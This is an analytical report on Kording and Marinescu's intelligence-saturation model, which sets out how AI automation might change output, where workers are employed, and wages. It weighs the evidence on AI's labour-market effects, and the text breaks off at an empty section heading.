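# Kording and Marinescu's intelligence-saturation model of AI, physical work and wages

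## Why more intelligence would bring smaller and smaller gains

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* is a working paper on how artificial intelligence might change output and wages. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu, both of the University of Pennsylvania, published it through the Brookings Institution in November 2025. They argue that adding intelligence while physical capacity stays fixed brings smaller and smaller gains, because an economy needs both and neither can easily replace the other.

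Kording and Marinescu are married, and in *Intelligence saturation*, a blog post about the paper, Kording recalls that each of them kept hearing one side of an argument at work. AI researchers are used to fast exponential change. When Kording and Marinescu were writing, the price of having an AI model do a given task was halving roughly every six months, while the stock of ordinary capital in the United States grew by about 3% a year and the population by less than 1%. Some researchers extend the AI trends to the whole economy and expect a "singularity", an unprecedented burst of growth. Many economists look instead at two centuries of fairly steady growth, to which electricity and computers contributed without changing its basic pattern, and expect AI to be another such general-purpose technology. Kording and Marinescu wanted a single model that could produce either outcome, so that the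 two camps would have to argue about measurable numbers.

Kording and Marinescu use "intelligence saturation" to mean that the gain from extra intelligence falls towards zero when physical inputs are fixed. In their model, this can happen even if AI takes over every task that people can do virtually and keeps getting cheaper and better after that.

### The two sectors

The argument uses the concept of an effector, a term from robotics and neuroscience for anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence directs effectors and reduces wasted effort. Once the waste is gone, the effectors are working at their physical limit, and a more intelligent controller can't improve the result. In an interview with Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, Kording gave the example of restacking a pile of books. A more intelligent person could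 probably do it faster, but hands need a certain minimum of time.

Kording and Marinescu divide the whole economy into an intelligence sector, which covers production that AI or people can do virtually, and a physical sector, which covers production that needs bodies, presence or machinery. Each sector uses both workers and capital, and most finished goods draw on both sectors. Schooling, for example, needs teaching materials, which AI could improve, and a teacher in a room with the pupils. School districts that went virtual during the COVID-19 pandemic had markedly worse results. A car factory needs controllers and machines. Smarter controllers raise throughput and reduce scrap until mechanical limits, safety rules and the balance of the production line hold back further gains.

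This division differs from the one labour economists have mostly used since 2003, when David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane sorted tasks into routine and non-routine, cognitive and manual. The physical sector includes every manual job, but also some highly cognitive jobs that a language model without a body cannot do. Surgery is the clearest example, and Kording and Marinescu add classroom teaching and live courtroom advocacy.

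The courtroom example is weaker than the surgical one. In a 2026 conversation with Marinescu, the economist Seth Benzell of Chapman University pointed out that courts heard arguments online during the pandemic. Marinescu replied that an online hearing, like online teaching, is a different product from the in-person version, and that what matters is how readily people accept one in place of the other. That seems right, but it means the boundary between the sectors depends partly on people's preferences. If litigants and judges came to regard video hearings as just as good, courtroom advocacy would move into the intelligence sector even though the work itself hadn't changed.

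There is decent evidence that the model's division between intelligence work and physical work is useful. Kording and Marinescu cite usage data from two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, which show less use or less applicability in jobs such as food preparation, transport and healthcare support. Survey data through the second quarter of 2026, charted by Dror Poleg, show that the hours workers report saving with generative AI vary by industry according to how much of the work is information handling. Marinescu said in 2026 that the next version of the paper would show that occupations with more telework during the pandemic score higher on a standard measure of exposure to language models. That version does not seem to be out, since Marinescu's own list of reports has only the one from November 2025. The correlation would not be surprising, because both measures roughly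 capture whether someone can do the job at a computer. It would also support only the sorting of jobs, since neither measure shows whether the two sectors' outputs complement each other.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The claim that they do need each other enters through one formula. Economists call it a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". If P is the output of the physical sector and I the output of the intelligence sector, total output Y is

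Y = [τP^ρ + (1−τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average with weights τ and 1−τ, then raises the result to the power 1/ρ. The weight τ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the physical sector matters. The exponent ρ, which must be below 1, sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1−ρ). If intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical output, cost-minimising producers raise their use of intelligence relative to physical output by σ%.

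The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, which makes ρ positive, and complements when σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative. (The paper calls these "gross" substitutes and complements.) Output has a ceiling only when ρ is negative. If ρ is −2/3, for example, I^ρ is 1 divided by I^(2/3), which shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows. The intelligence term then drops out of the bracket, leaving [τP^ρ]^(1/ρ), which is τ^(1/ρ)·P. Output approaches this value but never exceeds it, however large I becomes. When ρ is positive, the intelligence term grows without limit, and so does output.

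The gain from one more unit of intelligence is (1−τ)(Y/I)^(1−ρ). For complements, Y is bounded while I keeps rising, so the gain falls to zero. For substitutes, the gain also falls, but it levels off at a positive floor of (1−τ)^(1/ρ). The two camps therefore agree that returns diminish but disagree about whether they fall to zero.

The example below uses the model after full automation, when AI does all the intelligence tasks and everyone who works does physical work. With the paper's baseline values, τ is 0.2, ρ is −2/3 and P is fixed at about 1.24. Intelligence output is then the stock of AI capital raised to the power 0.94, where AI capital means effective computing power, including gains from better algorithms. The outputs below are this report's own calculations from the paper's equation, in arbitrary units, so only their ratios are meaningful.

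| AI capital | Output | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.4 | 31% |
| 18 | 6.0 | 43% |
| 36 | 7.6 | 55% |
| 72 | 9.2 | 66% |
| 9,000 | 13.6 | 98% |
| without limit | 13.9 | 100% |

Doubling AI capital from 9 to 18 adds 37% to output. The next doubling adds 28% and the one after that 20%. Once AI capital reaches 9,000, an unlimited further increase would add about 2%.

The table also shows that a bounded effect can be very large, since output more than triples between the top row and the ceiling. If AI capital doubled every six months, the fastest pace Kording and Marinescu simulate, it would go from 9 to 9,000 in about five years, and output would grow by an average of about 25% a year. That growth would be far above normal, though not a singularity, so complementarity alone does not produce the mild forecast.

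The ceiling also depends heavily on how strong the complementarity is. It is 5 times P at ρ = −1, about 11 times P at the baseline, and nearly ten million times P at ρ = −0.1, the weakest complementarity that Kording and Marinescu try. The last of these is too high to constrain anything, yet all three values of ρ count as complements. Nobody has measured ρ for these two sectors. Kording and Marinescu borrow an elasticity of 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligence input. They chose τ for illustration.

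The true elasticity may be higher than the book-stacking example suggests, because the example holds the task fixed, while an economy can also change what it makes. If restaurant meals are expensive and online entertainment is nearly free, people may buy fewer meals and more entertainment. Such switching counts towards ρ and raises it. The example also holds the effectors fixed. Whether smarter AI would soon supply better ones, especially robots, is a separate dispute.

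### The evidence for saturation

Kording and Marinescu offer several kinds of evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. All of it fits their account, but most of it fits other accounts about as well.

Kording and Marinescu begin with evidence about individuals. The psychologist Lewis Terman followed children with IQs above 140 for decades, and they did reasonably well in life but were not all great successes. In more recent data, cognitive ability dips slightly among the top 3% of earners. These findings show that test scores do not rank people by achievement, but they are weak evidence about what happens when an economy acquires vastly more intelligence while its machines stay the same.

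Scientific research is a better case because the quantity of intelligence applied to it has grown. Drawing on work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Kording and Marinescu report that the number of researchers keeps rising while research productivity falls by 8–10% a year. At that rate, the yield per unit of research effort halves every seven or eight years. Productivity in medical research kept falling even as laboratories filled with computers, which should have helped. But a physical bottleneck may not be the cause of the decline. Kording and Marinescu mention that researchers have probably already made the easier discoveries. If that explains the decline, more laboratories and test subjects would not restore the old rate, as they would if physical constraints were holding research back.

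Information technology is the closest historical case to the situation in the model. Computing power doubled about every two years for decades while the physical economy grew slowly. At its peak, in the 1990s and 2000s, the technology added no more than about one percentage point to annual growth in the United States and other rich countries. That is a large contribution by the standards of growth economics, but tiny compared with the growth in computing power. Saturation would explain the gap, but so would the narrow range of intelligence tasks that computers could do before modern AI. If that narrow range was the limit, a more capable AI would lift it.

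The last piece of evidence is the modest effect of chatbots. Experiments on particular tasks have found productivity gains of 15–56%, but surveys of people doing their ordinary jobs have found much smaller gains. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used surveys from late 2023 and 2024 of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. It reported that users saved an average of 3% of their time, with no detectable effect on earnings or hours. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) used a November 2024 US survey in which users reported saving 5.4% of their working hours. Kording and Marinescu put the saving across all workers, including those who don't use AI, at 1.4%.

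Kording and Marinescu take these small totals as a sign of saturation, but the American survey points to a simpler explanation, which is that the savings were small mainly because people used generative AI so little. Only 21.8% of workers had used it in the previous week, and it had assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of all working hours, according to the three economists' St. Louis Fed post. Since it saved 1.4% of all working hours, each assisted hour saved at least a quarter of an hour on average.

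In the same economists' quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share of all working hours saved has since risen from 1.6% in early 2025 to 2.0% at the end of that year and 2.2% in the first quarter of 2026. But Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, still found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, even though most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots and workers reported benefits. A later abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption. These results cover only wages and hours, so a firm could be producing more with the same staff at the same pay without any change in either measure.

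Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, lists several reasons why gains on single tasks might be slow to reach the national statistics: workers lack training, firms spend heavily on reorganisation before they see results, and a programmer who writes code twice as fast still waits for reviews and meetings. Only the last reason resembles saturation, and its bottleneck is mostly other intelligence work. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives that Imas describes, about 70% of firms used AI, and more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. By March 2026, Imas thought revised American productivity data were starting to show gains from AI, though other economists still dispute this.

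Weak early models, slow adoption and saturation would all produce the same pattern, and two or three years of chatbot data are not enough to tell them apart. Kording and Marinescu also cite a report that only 5% of firms had succeeded in putting custom AI tools to work, and suggest this may be another sign of saturation. This is their weakest evidence, because a tool that a firm never got running provides no information about the returns to intelligence.

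### The income-share objection

Benzell pointed in the same conversation to the rising share of US income going to educated workers, which is harder to reconcile with the model. Over the past fifty years the United States has greatly expanded the education of its workforce, which looks like a large increase in the supply of intelligence. A rising share would be expected if intelligence and physical output were substitutes. If they are complements, intelligence's share of national income should fall as intelligence becomes plentiful. The intelligence sector's share is (1−τ)I^ρ divided by the sum of both terms in the bracket, and when ρ is negative this share shrinks as I grows. In the worked example, it drops from 54% when AI capital is 9 to 43% at 18 and under 2% at 9,000.

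Marinescu answered that the share going to capital had also risen during the decades of information technology, which she described as an early stage of the same revolution. Benzell asked whether the rise was really in capital's share or in the share of profits, and they did not settle the question.

The answer helps only if the capital that earned the extra income was physical. The paper counts computers and software as part of the intelligence sector, so if they earned it, the intelligence share rose even more than Benzell supposed. A stronger reply would be that educated workers are a poor proxy for the intelligence sector, because the model counts some educated workers, such as surgeons and teachers, as physical.

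Kording and Marinescu could also suppose that the weights in the formula have drifted, with τ falling as the economy came to rely more on information. Intelligence's share of income could then rise even if the two inputs are complements. But a lower τ also raises the ceiling, which is τ^(1/ρ)·P. With ρ at its baseline value, halving τ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the ceiling almost three times as high. If τ has been falling for fifty years, a ceiling calculated from today's values may be too low for the economy that eventually approaches it.

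## How automation moves workers and changes their wages

In the model, wages depend on where people work as well as on the ceiling on output. Automation takes over tasks that people did in the intelligence sector, and the workers it displaces can move only to the physical sector.

### The two production functions

The physical sector combines physical capital K_P, such as machines and buildings, with physical workers L_P. Kording and Marinescu give it a CES function of its own:

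P = [α_P·K_P^(ρ_P) + (1−α_P)·L_P^(ρ_P)]^(1/ρ_P)

The weight α_P sets how much capital matters to output, and ρ_P sets how easily capital replaces workers. At the baseline elasticity of 0.6, capital and workers are complements. If the amount of capital stays fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the one before.

The intelligence sector combines AI capital K_I with intelligence workers L_I, and its formula is less familiar:

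I = [α_I^(1−ρ_I)·K_I^(ρ_I) + (1−α_I)^(1−ρ_I)·L_I^(ρ_I)]^(θ_I/ρ_I)

Here α_I is the automated share, the fraction of intelligence tasks that AI does instead of people. The weights come from treating the sector as a long list of tasks, such as writing text or making tables. Kording and Marinescu take this approach from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. AI capital is spread evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K_I/α_I. Workers are spread evenly over the rest, so each of those gets L_I/(1−α_I). Adding up the tasks gives the formula.

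The exponent ρ_I sets how easily one intelligence task replaces another. The baseline elasticity of substitution is 2.2, so the tasks are substitutes. The last parameter, θ_I, allows for diminishing returns to scale. At its baseline value of 0.94, doubling both AI and workers raises intelligence output by about 92%.

The formula holds only if AI is abundant, which Kording and Marinescu define as K_I/L_I > α_I/(1−α_I). This is equivalent to K_I/α_I > L_I/(1−α_I), which means that each automated task has more AI than each human task has labour, where one unit of AI does as much as one unit of labour. Labour is then scarcer and more expensive, so firms use AI for every task it can do, and automating one more task raises intelligence output.

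### Where people end up working

The physical employment share, β, is the fraction of workers in the physical sector. Workers in the model are identical and can change sector at no cost. If physical jobs pay more, people move into them. Pay there falls as more workers share the same machines, and pay in intelligence jobs rises as workers leave. The movement stops when both sectors pay the same. Kording and Marinescu prove that this happens at exactly one value of β, but no simple formula gives that value, so they find it numerically.

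Raising α_I squeezes the remaining intelligence workers into fewer tasks, so each of them adds less and some leave for physical work. There is a possible counterforce. If buyers readily swap physical products for cheap intelligence products, or if the remaining human tasks are hard to do without, demand for those tasks could pull workers back. Kording and Marinescu show that workers still move into the physical sector whenever

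ρ ≤ ρ_I/θ_I

Since θ_I is close to 1, the condition roughly means that replacing physical output with intelligence is no easier than replacing one intelligence task with another. At the baseline, ρ is −0.67 and ρ_I/θ_I is 0.58, so the condition holds easily. It is sufficient but not necessary, so workers may move into physical jobs even where it fails.

Adding AI capital, which raises K_I, makes AI more plentiful or more efficient at the tasks it already does, without taking tasks from workers. It can still shift some workers between sectors by changing how much their work adds to output. In the model, more AI capital tends to raise wages, while wage losses come from replacing workers. Kording and Marinescu note that this makes an AI tax tricky to design, because it would discourage both replacing workers and adding AI capital.

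The automated share, α_I, can also fall if new kinds of intelligence work appear that only people can do. Workers then have a reason to come back.

### Output per physical worker

The wage equals what one more physical worker adds to final output. With the total workforce set to 1, that is

w = τ(1−α_P)·Y^(1−ρ)·P^(ρ−ρ_P)·β^(ρ_P−1)

The baseline sets ρ equal to ρ_P. The exponent on P is then zero, so P drops out, and the rest simplifies to

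w = τ(1−α_P)·(Y/β)^(1−ρ)

Since τ and α_P are constants, the wage rises and falls with output per physical worker. For a small step in automation, the percentage change in the wage is (1−ρ) times the difference between the percentage change in Y and the percentage change in β.

The growth in Y raises wages through the scale effect, while the growth in β lowers them through the reallocation effect. *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an article by Kording and Marinescu for the publication Transformer, gives the example of a restaurant that uses AI to improve its marketing and food purchases. The staff become more productive, which is the scale effect. If people who used to do the marketing now want kitchen jobs, and there are no more kitchens than before, this puts downward pressure on pay.

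At the baseline, 1−ρ is about 1.67. If output rises by 3% and β by 2%, the wage rises by about 1.7%. If β rises by 4%, the wage falls by about 1.7%. When ρ and ρ_P differ, the general formula adds a third effect. The extra physical output that the arriving workers produce raises wages if ρ is above ρ_P and lowers them if ρ is below ρ_P.

The results below come from solving the equations with the baseline values and AI capital fixed at 9. Output is in the same arbitrary units as before.

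| Intelligence tasks automated (α_I) | Workers in the physical sector (β) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 71% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 93% | 4.2 |

Between the first two rows, output and β both rise by about two-thirds, so wages change little. Between the last two rows, output rises by about 20% and β by about 30%, and wages fall. Workers' share of total income shrinks in both cases. It drops by about two-fifths in the first, because output grows much more than wages.

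### The employment share as a warning sign

Under the abundance assumption, automation always raises output. By the wage formula, it can therefore lower wages only if β rises, meaning that the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls. This also holds in the general case, because a physical worker's contribution shrinks only when more workers share the same machines.

Wages fall only when β grows faster than output. In the table, β rises in both stretches, but wages are lower at the end of only one. For a small step in automation, the percentage gain in total output equals the intelligence sector's share of income times the percentage gain in intelligence output with workers held in place. Moving a worker doesn't change total output at that point, because a worker adds the same value in either sector. Suppose the intelligence sector earns half of all income and automation raises its output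 by 4%. Total output then rises by 2%, and wages fall if β rises by more than 2%, which from a starting point of 30% means anything above 30.6%. Ordinary employment surveys could easily miss a change that small or show one by chance.

Kording and Marinescu suggest watching the employment share for this reason. One sentence in their Transformer article mistakenly says that wages can't fall unless the share of workers in intelligence jobs rises. The share has to fall, as the paper correctly states.

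### Falling prices

A natural objection is that the model ignores falling prices. If AI makes design work or legal advice nearly free, people might be able to buy more than before even if their pay falls.

The model's wage, w, is what a worker adds to output, Y. It is measured in units of the final good, so it is a real wage. When intelligence gets cheaper, the same amount of money buys more of the final good, and w already includes that gain. If w falls, a day's work buys less overall, even though AI has made some things cheaper.

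The objection is partly right about individuals. The model has only one final good, so everyone in effect buys the same mix of things. In reality, a family that spends most of its money on rent and childcare would gain less than average from cheap software. Wages are also not the only source of income. When output rises and wages fall, the gains go to the owners of the AI and the machines, some of whom are workers.

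### What the employment data show so far

Kording and Marinescu apply their indicator to the results of *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025), which measured how far AI and machine learning could affect workers' tasks between 2010 and 2023. On their reading, demand for labour fell in exposed jobs but rose overall, so the net effects were muted. Firms that did not use AI grew less, which reduced the employment share of less exposed occupations such as food preparation. That would mean β had changed little or even declined, in which case automation should have been raising wages.

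This is a reasonable use of the indicator because the estimates concern worker movement caused by AI, whereas β can change for many other reasons. But it relies on inference from the occupations that were exposed rather than on a direct measurement of β, and nearly all of the data predate the general use of chatbots.

No regular statistic seems to measure β as the model defines it. For 2023, Kording and Marinescu offer several stand-ins from US surveys. About 30% of workers needed to use their feet or legs, 34% did no keyboarding, and 44% worked in manual occupations. The last figure leaves out surgeons and classroom teachers, whom the model counts as physical. Adding everyone in education and the healthcare professions, from the same wage statistics, raises it to about 56%, though some of those people could work remotely. The starting level matters for the wage formula because an increase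 of one percentage point is a 3.3% rise in β from 30%, but only a 1.8% rise from 56%.

The closest data from 2026 group jobs by their exposure to AI, which is not quite the same as whether people can do them remotely. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* cites official US figures showing that jobs in 18 exposed occupations fell by 0.2% while total payrolls grew by 0.8%, so those occupations' share of employment fell by about 1% of its previous level. If the 18 are typical of intelligence work, β is rising slightly. They may not be typical, though. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, describes employment in highly exposed occupations as fairly stable and reports that online job postings for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations.

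Other studies also disagree. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a March 2026 review by the economist Jed Kolko, describes payroll data showing that employment fell more for young workers in exposed occupations but differed little among older workers. It also describes a study of a public household survey in which unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations.

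The mix of new jobs looks something like the shift in the model. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which summarises a CNBC report in *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), US technology and professional services firms have been laying people off while hotels, restaurants and healthcare supply most of the new jobs. Real wages and salaries fell by 0.4% in the year to June 2026, and labour's share of output in the non-farm business sector fell to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

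These figures don't establish that the wage decline described in the model has begun. Wage growth was unusually fast after the pandemic and has since returned to roughly its earlier pace. New jobs in low-paid industries also pull down the average wage even if nobody's pay changes, which can't happen in a model with a single wage. In the model, labour's share falls both before and after wages peak, so a record low share doesn't show whether wages have peaked.

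### Lower pay without job losses

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, report that real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points lower in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, with no detectable effect on employment. This pattern is hard to explain with the model. They matched 321 occupations to data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, and classed an occupation as highly exposed if AI was assisting with at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Eleven met that standard, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers. They then compared real wage changes in the two groups, treating 2015–2022 as the period before AI and 2023–2025 as the period after. They suggest that firms are taking the productivity gains from AI by holding down pay instead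 of cutting staff.

The sample is very small, and the result is fragile. Lowering the cutoff for high exposure from 0.5 to 0.4 shrinks the effect to 1.9%. Raising the cutoff to 0.6 shrinks the effect to 1.7%, which is not statistically significant. The main estimate is more than three times as large as either figure, although Edlich and Slok write that it falls between them. The stricter cutoff removes only four occupations (database architects, financial analysts, software testers and statistical assistants), so most of the main estimate seems to depend on them.

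The study's appendix gives another reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2024, average real pay fell by about 0.9% across the eleven occupations and rose by about 0.4% across all 321, a gap of only 1.3 percentage points. The rest of the 6.7 must come from the comparison with earlier years or from 2025. The study's most dramatic figure, a 24.3% effect for service workers, comes from a subsample that Edlich and Slok acknowledge is small. Medical transcriptionists are the only service occupation among the eleven.

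Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute also finds the sample too small to be convincing, 凤凰网 reports. He adds that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other kinds of labour, so part of the gap would reflect gains for other workers. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* similarly suggests that data-centre construction may be raising pay for electricians and builders. Several of the economists who worked with Hampole have since found the opposite of what Apollo found. In slides for *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues report that exposed workers have gained on average relative to others, especially where firms do their own AI research.

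Even if the Apollo result were solid, it would not test the model directly, because the study's groups don't match the model's sectors. The study classes software developers, lawyers and economists as less exposed, though much of their work belongs to the intelligence sector. A more basic problem is that the model assumes workers are identical and move freely, so everyone earns the same wage and programmers cannot lose ground relative to electricians.

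Kording and Marinescu acknowledge both simplifications, and point to research showing that people who lose their jobs can suffer large drops in earnings even if average wages eventually rise. The effects also depend on skills. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two occupations that computers changed. Over the past 40 years, according to their figures reported by 凤凰网, employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% and their pay rose by 39%, while employment of inventory clerks rose by 175% and their pay fell by 13%. Autor argues that the effect depends on whether technology takes over the expert part of a job or makes the job easier to enter, a difference that a model with one type of worker can't represent.

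The warning sign also depends on the assumption that workers move freely. If automation arrives quickly and workers need years to retrain, β hardly changes at first. Pay in intelligence jobs falls relative to pay in physical jobs, under the same condition that would otherwise make workers move, and physical workers benefit from the scale effect without the crowding. This would look much like the pattern that Edlich and Slok report. Anyone watching only the employment share would miss the loss of pay until the affected workers began to change jobs.

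## The wage paths the model produces

The parameter values in the wage formula determine whether the scale effect outweighs the reallocation effect. Kording and Marinescu took some of these values from data and chose others to make wages rise and then fall.

### The baseline values

| Quantity | Baseline | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between the two sectors | 0.6 | Estimate for capital and labour in US manufacturing |
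| Elasticity between physical capital and physical workers | 0.6 | The same estimate |
| Elasticity between intelligence tasks | 2.2 | Estimate for similar physical goods |
| Returns to scale in intelligence (θ_I) | 0.94 | Estimate for professional services |
| Physical capital (K_P) | 1.38 | 4.6 units per worker, with 30% of workers in physical jobs |
| AI capital (K_I) | 9 | Chosen to make AI abundant |
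| Weight of the physical sector (τ) | 0.2 | Chosen to illustrate a hump |
| Weight of capital in physical work (α_P) | 0.7 | Chosen to illustrate a hump |

Even the values taken from data were mostly estimated for something other than what the model applies them to. The value of 2.2, for instance, measures how readily buyers swap one physical good for a similar one, but the model applies it to intelligence tasks.

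The last two rows matter most for interpreting the results. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that τ and α_P have no straightforward counterpart in the data. They also report that wages follow a hump under most of the values they tried, but this is weak evidence that a hump is likely, because they changed one value at a time from a baseline they had picked for its hump. The baseline run shows only that a hump is possible, and Kording writes in his blog post that the hump "isn't a prediction".

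The elasticity between the sectors could in principle be estimated from data, and one independent attempt has been made to estimate something close to it. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, studied the elasticity between remote and in-person work and arrived at values far above 0.6. His preferred proxy was the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour. A review of 682 estimates put most of them between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias raised the likely value to about 4. A fit to US data covering the pandemic gave 12.9, which Barnett says to take "with a huge grain of salt". His pessimistic floor was 0.5, which economists often assume for food and other goods.

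None of these is a good measurement. Surgeons and teachers are skilled but work in person, while many call-centre workers are less skilled and can work from home. The pandemic figure probably overstates the elasticity, because the work that moved online was the best suited to it and government spending was propping up output at the time. Still, the manufacturing proxy isn't obviously better, and the choice between them greatly changes the predicted wage. With an elasticity of 4 and everything else at the baseline, the wage would be about four-fifths lower at full automation than with no automation.

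### The run with AI capital fixed

In the main run, automation rises from zero to 100% of intelligence tasks while AI capital and physical capital stay fixed. Unless a source is named, the wage and output figures in this section are this report's calculations from the paper's equations. The units are arbitrary.

| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in the physical sector (β) | Wage |
|---|---|---|
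| 0% | 18% | 0.65 |
| 14% | 47% | 0.85 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.87 |
| 37% | 64% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 71% | 0.85 |
| 70% | 81% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 93% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.70 |

In the baseline, wages rise by about a third as automation increases, then lose about a fifth of their peak value. At full automation, they are 7% higher than with no automation.

The model's equations put the wage peak at close to 30% automation. Press reports give 37%, a figure that is not in the paper's text, but the difference hardly matters because wages vary by about 0.3% between 25% and 37% automation. Wages make over nine-tenths of their total gain by 14% automation, and about 70% of the later loss comes after automation passes 70%.

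### What changes the path

Changing one baseline value at a time substantially shifts where the wage path ends. Kording and Marinescu tried the alternatives below.

| Change from the baseline | Wage with no automation | Wage at full automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.70 | +7% |
| Elasticity between sectors 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 0.64 | 0.81 | +27% |
| Elasticity between sectors 0.9 (ρ = −0.1) | 0.67 | 0.43 | −37% |
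| τ = 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.71 | +21% |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | −25% |
| α_P = 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.10 | +81% |
| α_P = 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.48 | −30% |
| θ_I = 1 | 0.68 | 0.78 | +16% |
| θ_I = 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.33 | −31% |
| Physical capital doubled | 0.71 | 0.94 | +32% |

The hump depends on the values chosen for τ and α_P to produce it, and changing either one can remove it. Wages never fall if τ is 0.35 or if α_P is 0.5. With a larger τ, the economy relies more on physical output, so the work that people move into is more valuable. With a smaller α_P, physical output depends less on machines and more on people, so newcomers crowd each other less.

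Raising the elasticity between the sectors has the opposite effect. The easier it is to replace physical output with intelligence, the less physical work gains in value when intelligence becomes cheap and abundant. In the baseline, wages end slightly above where they started, but raising the elasticity from 0.6 to about 0.64 is enough to erase that gain, and the present evidence doesn't justify choosing 0.6 over 0.64.

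Stronger diminishing returns within the intelligence sector (a lower θ_I) weaken the scale effect, so wages can start falling earlier in the process.

The table omits the elasticity between intelligence tasks, set by ρ_I, because it doesn't affect either end of the path. People do every task at the start, and once AI does every task, ρ_I drops out of the equations. In between, it affects wages more than anything else. If tasks are hard to swap for one another (ρ_I = −0.1), the people still doing the remaining ones become very valuable. Wages roughly double, peaking when a little under 60% of tasks are automated, and then almost halve on the way to the same 0.70. Kording and Marinescu suspect that tasks will become harder to swap as automation proceeds, since the last ones left to people may be those where people have a particular advantage. In that case, wages could rise for a long time and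 still drop steeply later.

### When AI capital grows too

The fixed-AI run leaves out the very fast growth of AI capital. Kording and Marinescu therefore ran three more simulations, in which AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years and AI capital keeps doubling during and after that period. The figures below assume that AI capital starts at 9 and that automation proceeds at a steady rate.

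| Run | Starting wage | Wage after five years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ρ, AI doubling every 6 months | 0.65 | 4.65 | Levels off at about 4.8 |
| Baseline ρ, AI doubling every 24 months | 0.65 | 2.1 | Keeps rising towards the same 4.8 |
| Substitutes (ρ = 0.25), AI doubling every 24 months | 0.69 | 0.81 | Rises without limit |

Wages fall only in the third run, where they rise to about 1.45 after roughly three years and then drop by more than 40% before full automation. In the other two runs, extra AI capital raises the value of physical work faster than the arriving workers lower it.

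A little growth in AI capital would cancel the wage loss in the fixed-AI run. If AI capital were 31% larger by the time automation was complete, the final wage would match that run's peak. If AI capital doubles every six months, it grows by that much in about ten weeks.

The wage gains in the first two runs are too large to take literally, but their direction is informative. A sevenfold rise in five years follows from assuming that the economy uses all new computing power immediately and that displaced workers move straight into physical jobs. The fixed-AI run is meant for a short burst of automation in which capital has no time to adjust. In Penn Today, Marinescu describes it as a thought experiment in which "AI is not growing, but we have a ton of it". Automating every intelligence task would presumably take years, and AI capital seems unlikely to stay fixed for that long.

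The third run also shows why easy substitution hurts wages during automation but helps them afterward. During automation, it weakens the boost that physical work gets from cheap intelligence, just as workers are crowding into that work. After full automation, no workers are left to move, so extra AI can only raise wages, and with substitutes there is no ceiling on output to limit the rise. If AI capital kept doubling every two years, wages in the third run, relative to their starting level, would pass the ceiling of the other two runs, relative to theirs, about eight years after full automation.

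Penn Today reports that wages would keep growing if the two sectors were perfectly substitutable. In the model's equations, however, more AI does not raise wages in that case, because a unit of physical output is worth the same however much intelligence there is. Unlimited wage growth requires an elasticity of substitution that is above 1 but finite.

### The press accounts of a coming peak

News coverage has mostly described the fixed-AI run. In the Business Insider story *AI May Lift Wages — Then Crush Them, Professors Say*, Spirlet (2025) describes a brief boom in pay followed by a decline that could erase the early gains. Briefly, in *AI pay gains could peak soon*, a digest of another Business Insider story, gives the 37% threshold and says it could be reached sooner than many expect if adoption speeds up. Penn SP2, Marinescu's school, puts the threshold at about a third of cognitive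 tasks in its notice *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*.

These accounts follow the paper's emphasis, since the paper calls the fixed-AI run its baseline. But the 37% threshold applies only to that run. With the same elasticities and growing AI capital, wages keep rising past 37%. Even in the fixed-AI run, "crush" is too strong, because workers keep about a fifth of the early gain.

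*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. At that level, wages in the fixed-AI run are past their peak but still 31% above where they started. In Korinek and colleagues' model, displaced workers search for new jobs, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the extreme scenario. Kording and Marinescu's model has no unemployment, so a smooth wage path in it could leave out a good deal of hardship.

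### Has AI already done 14% of the work?

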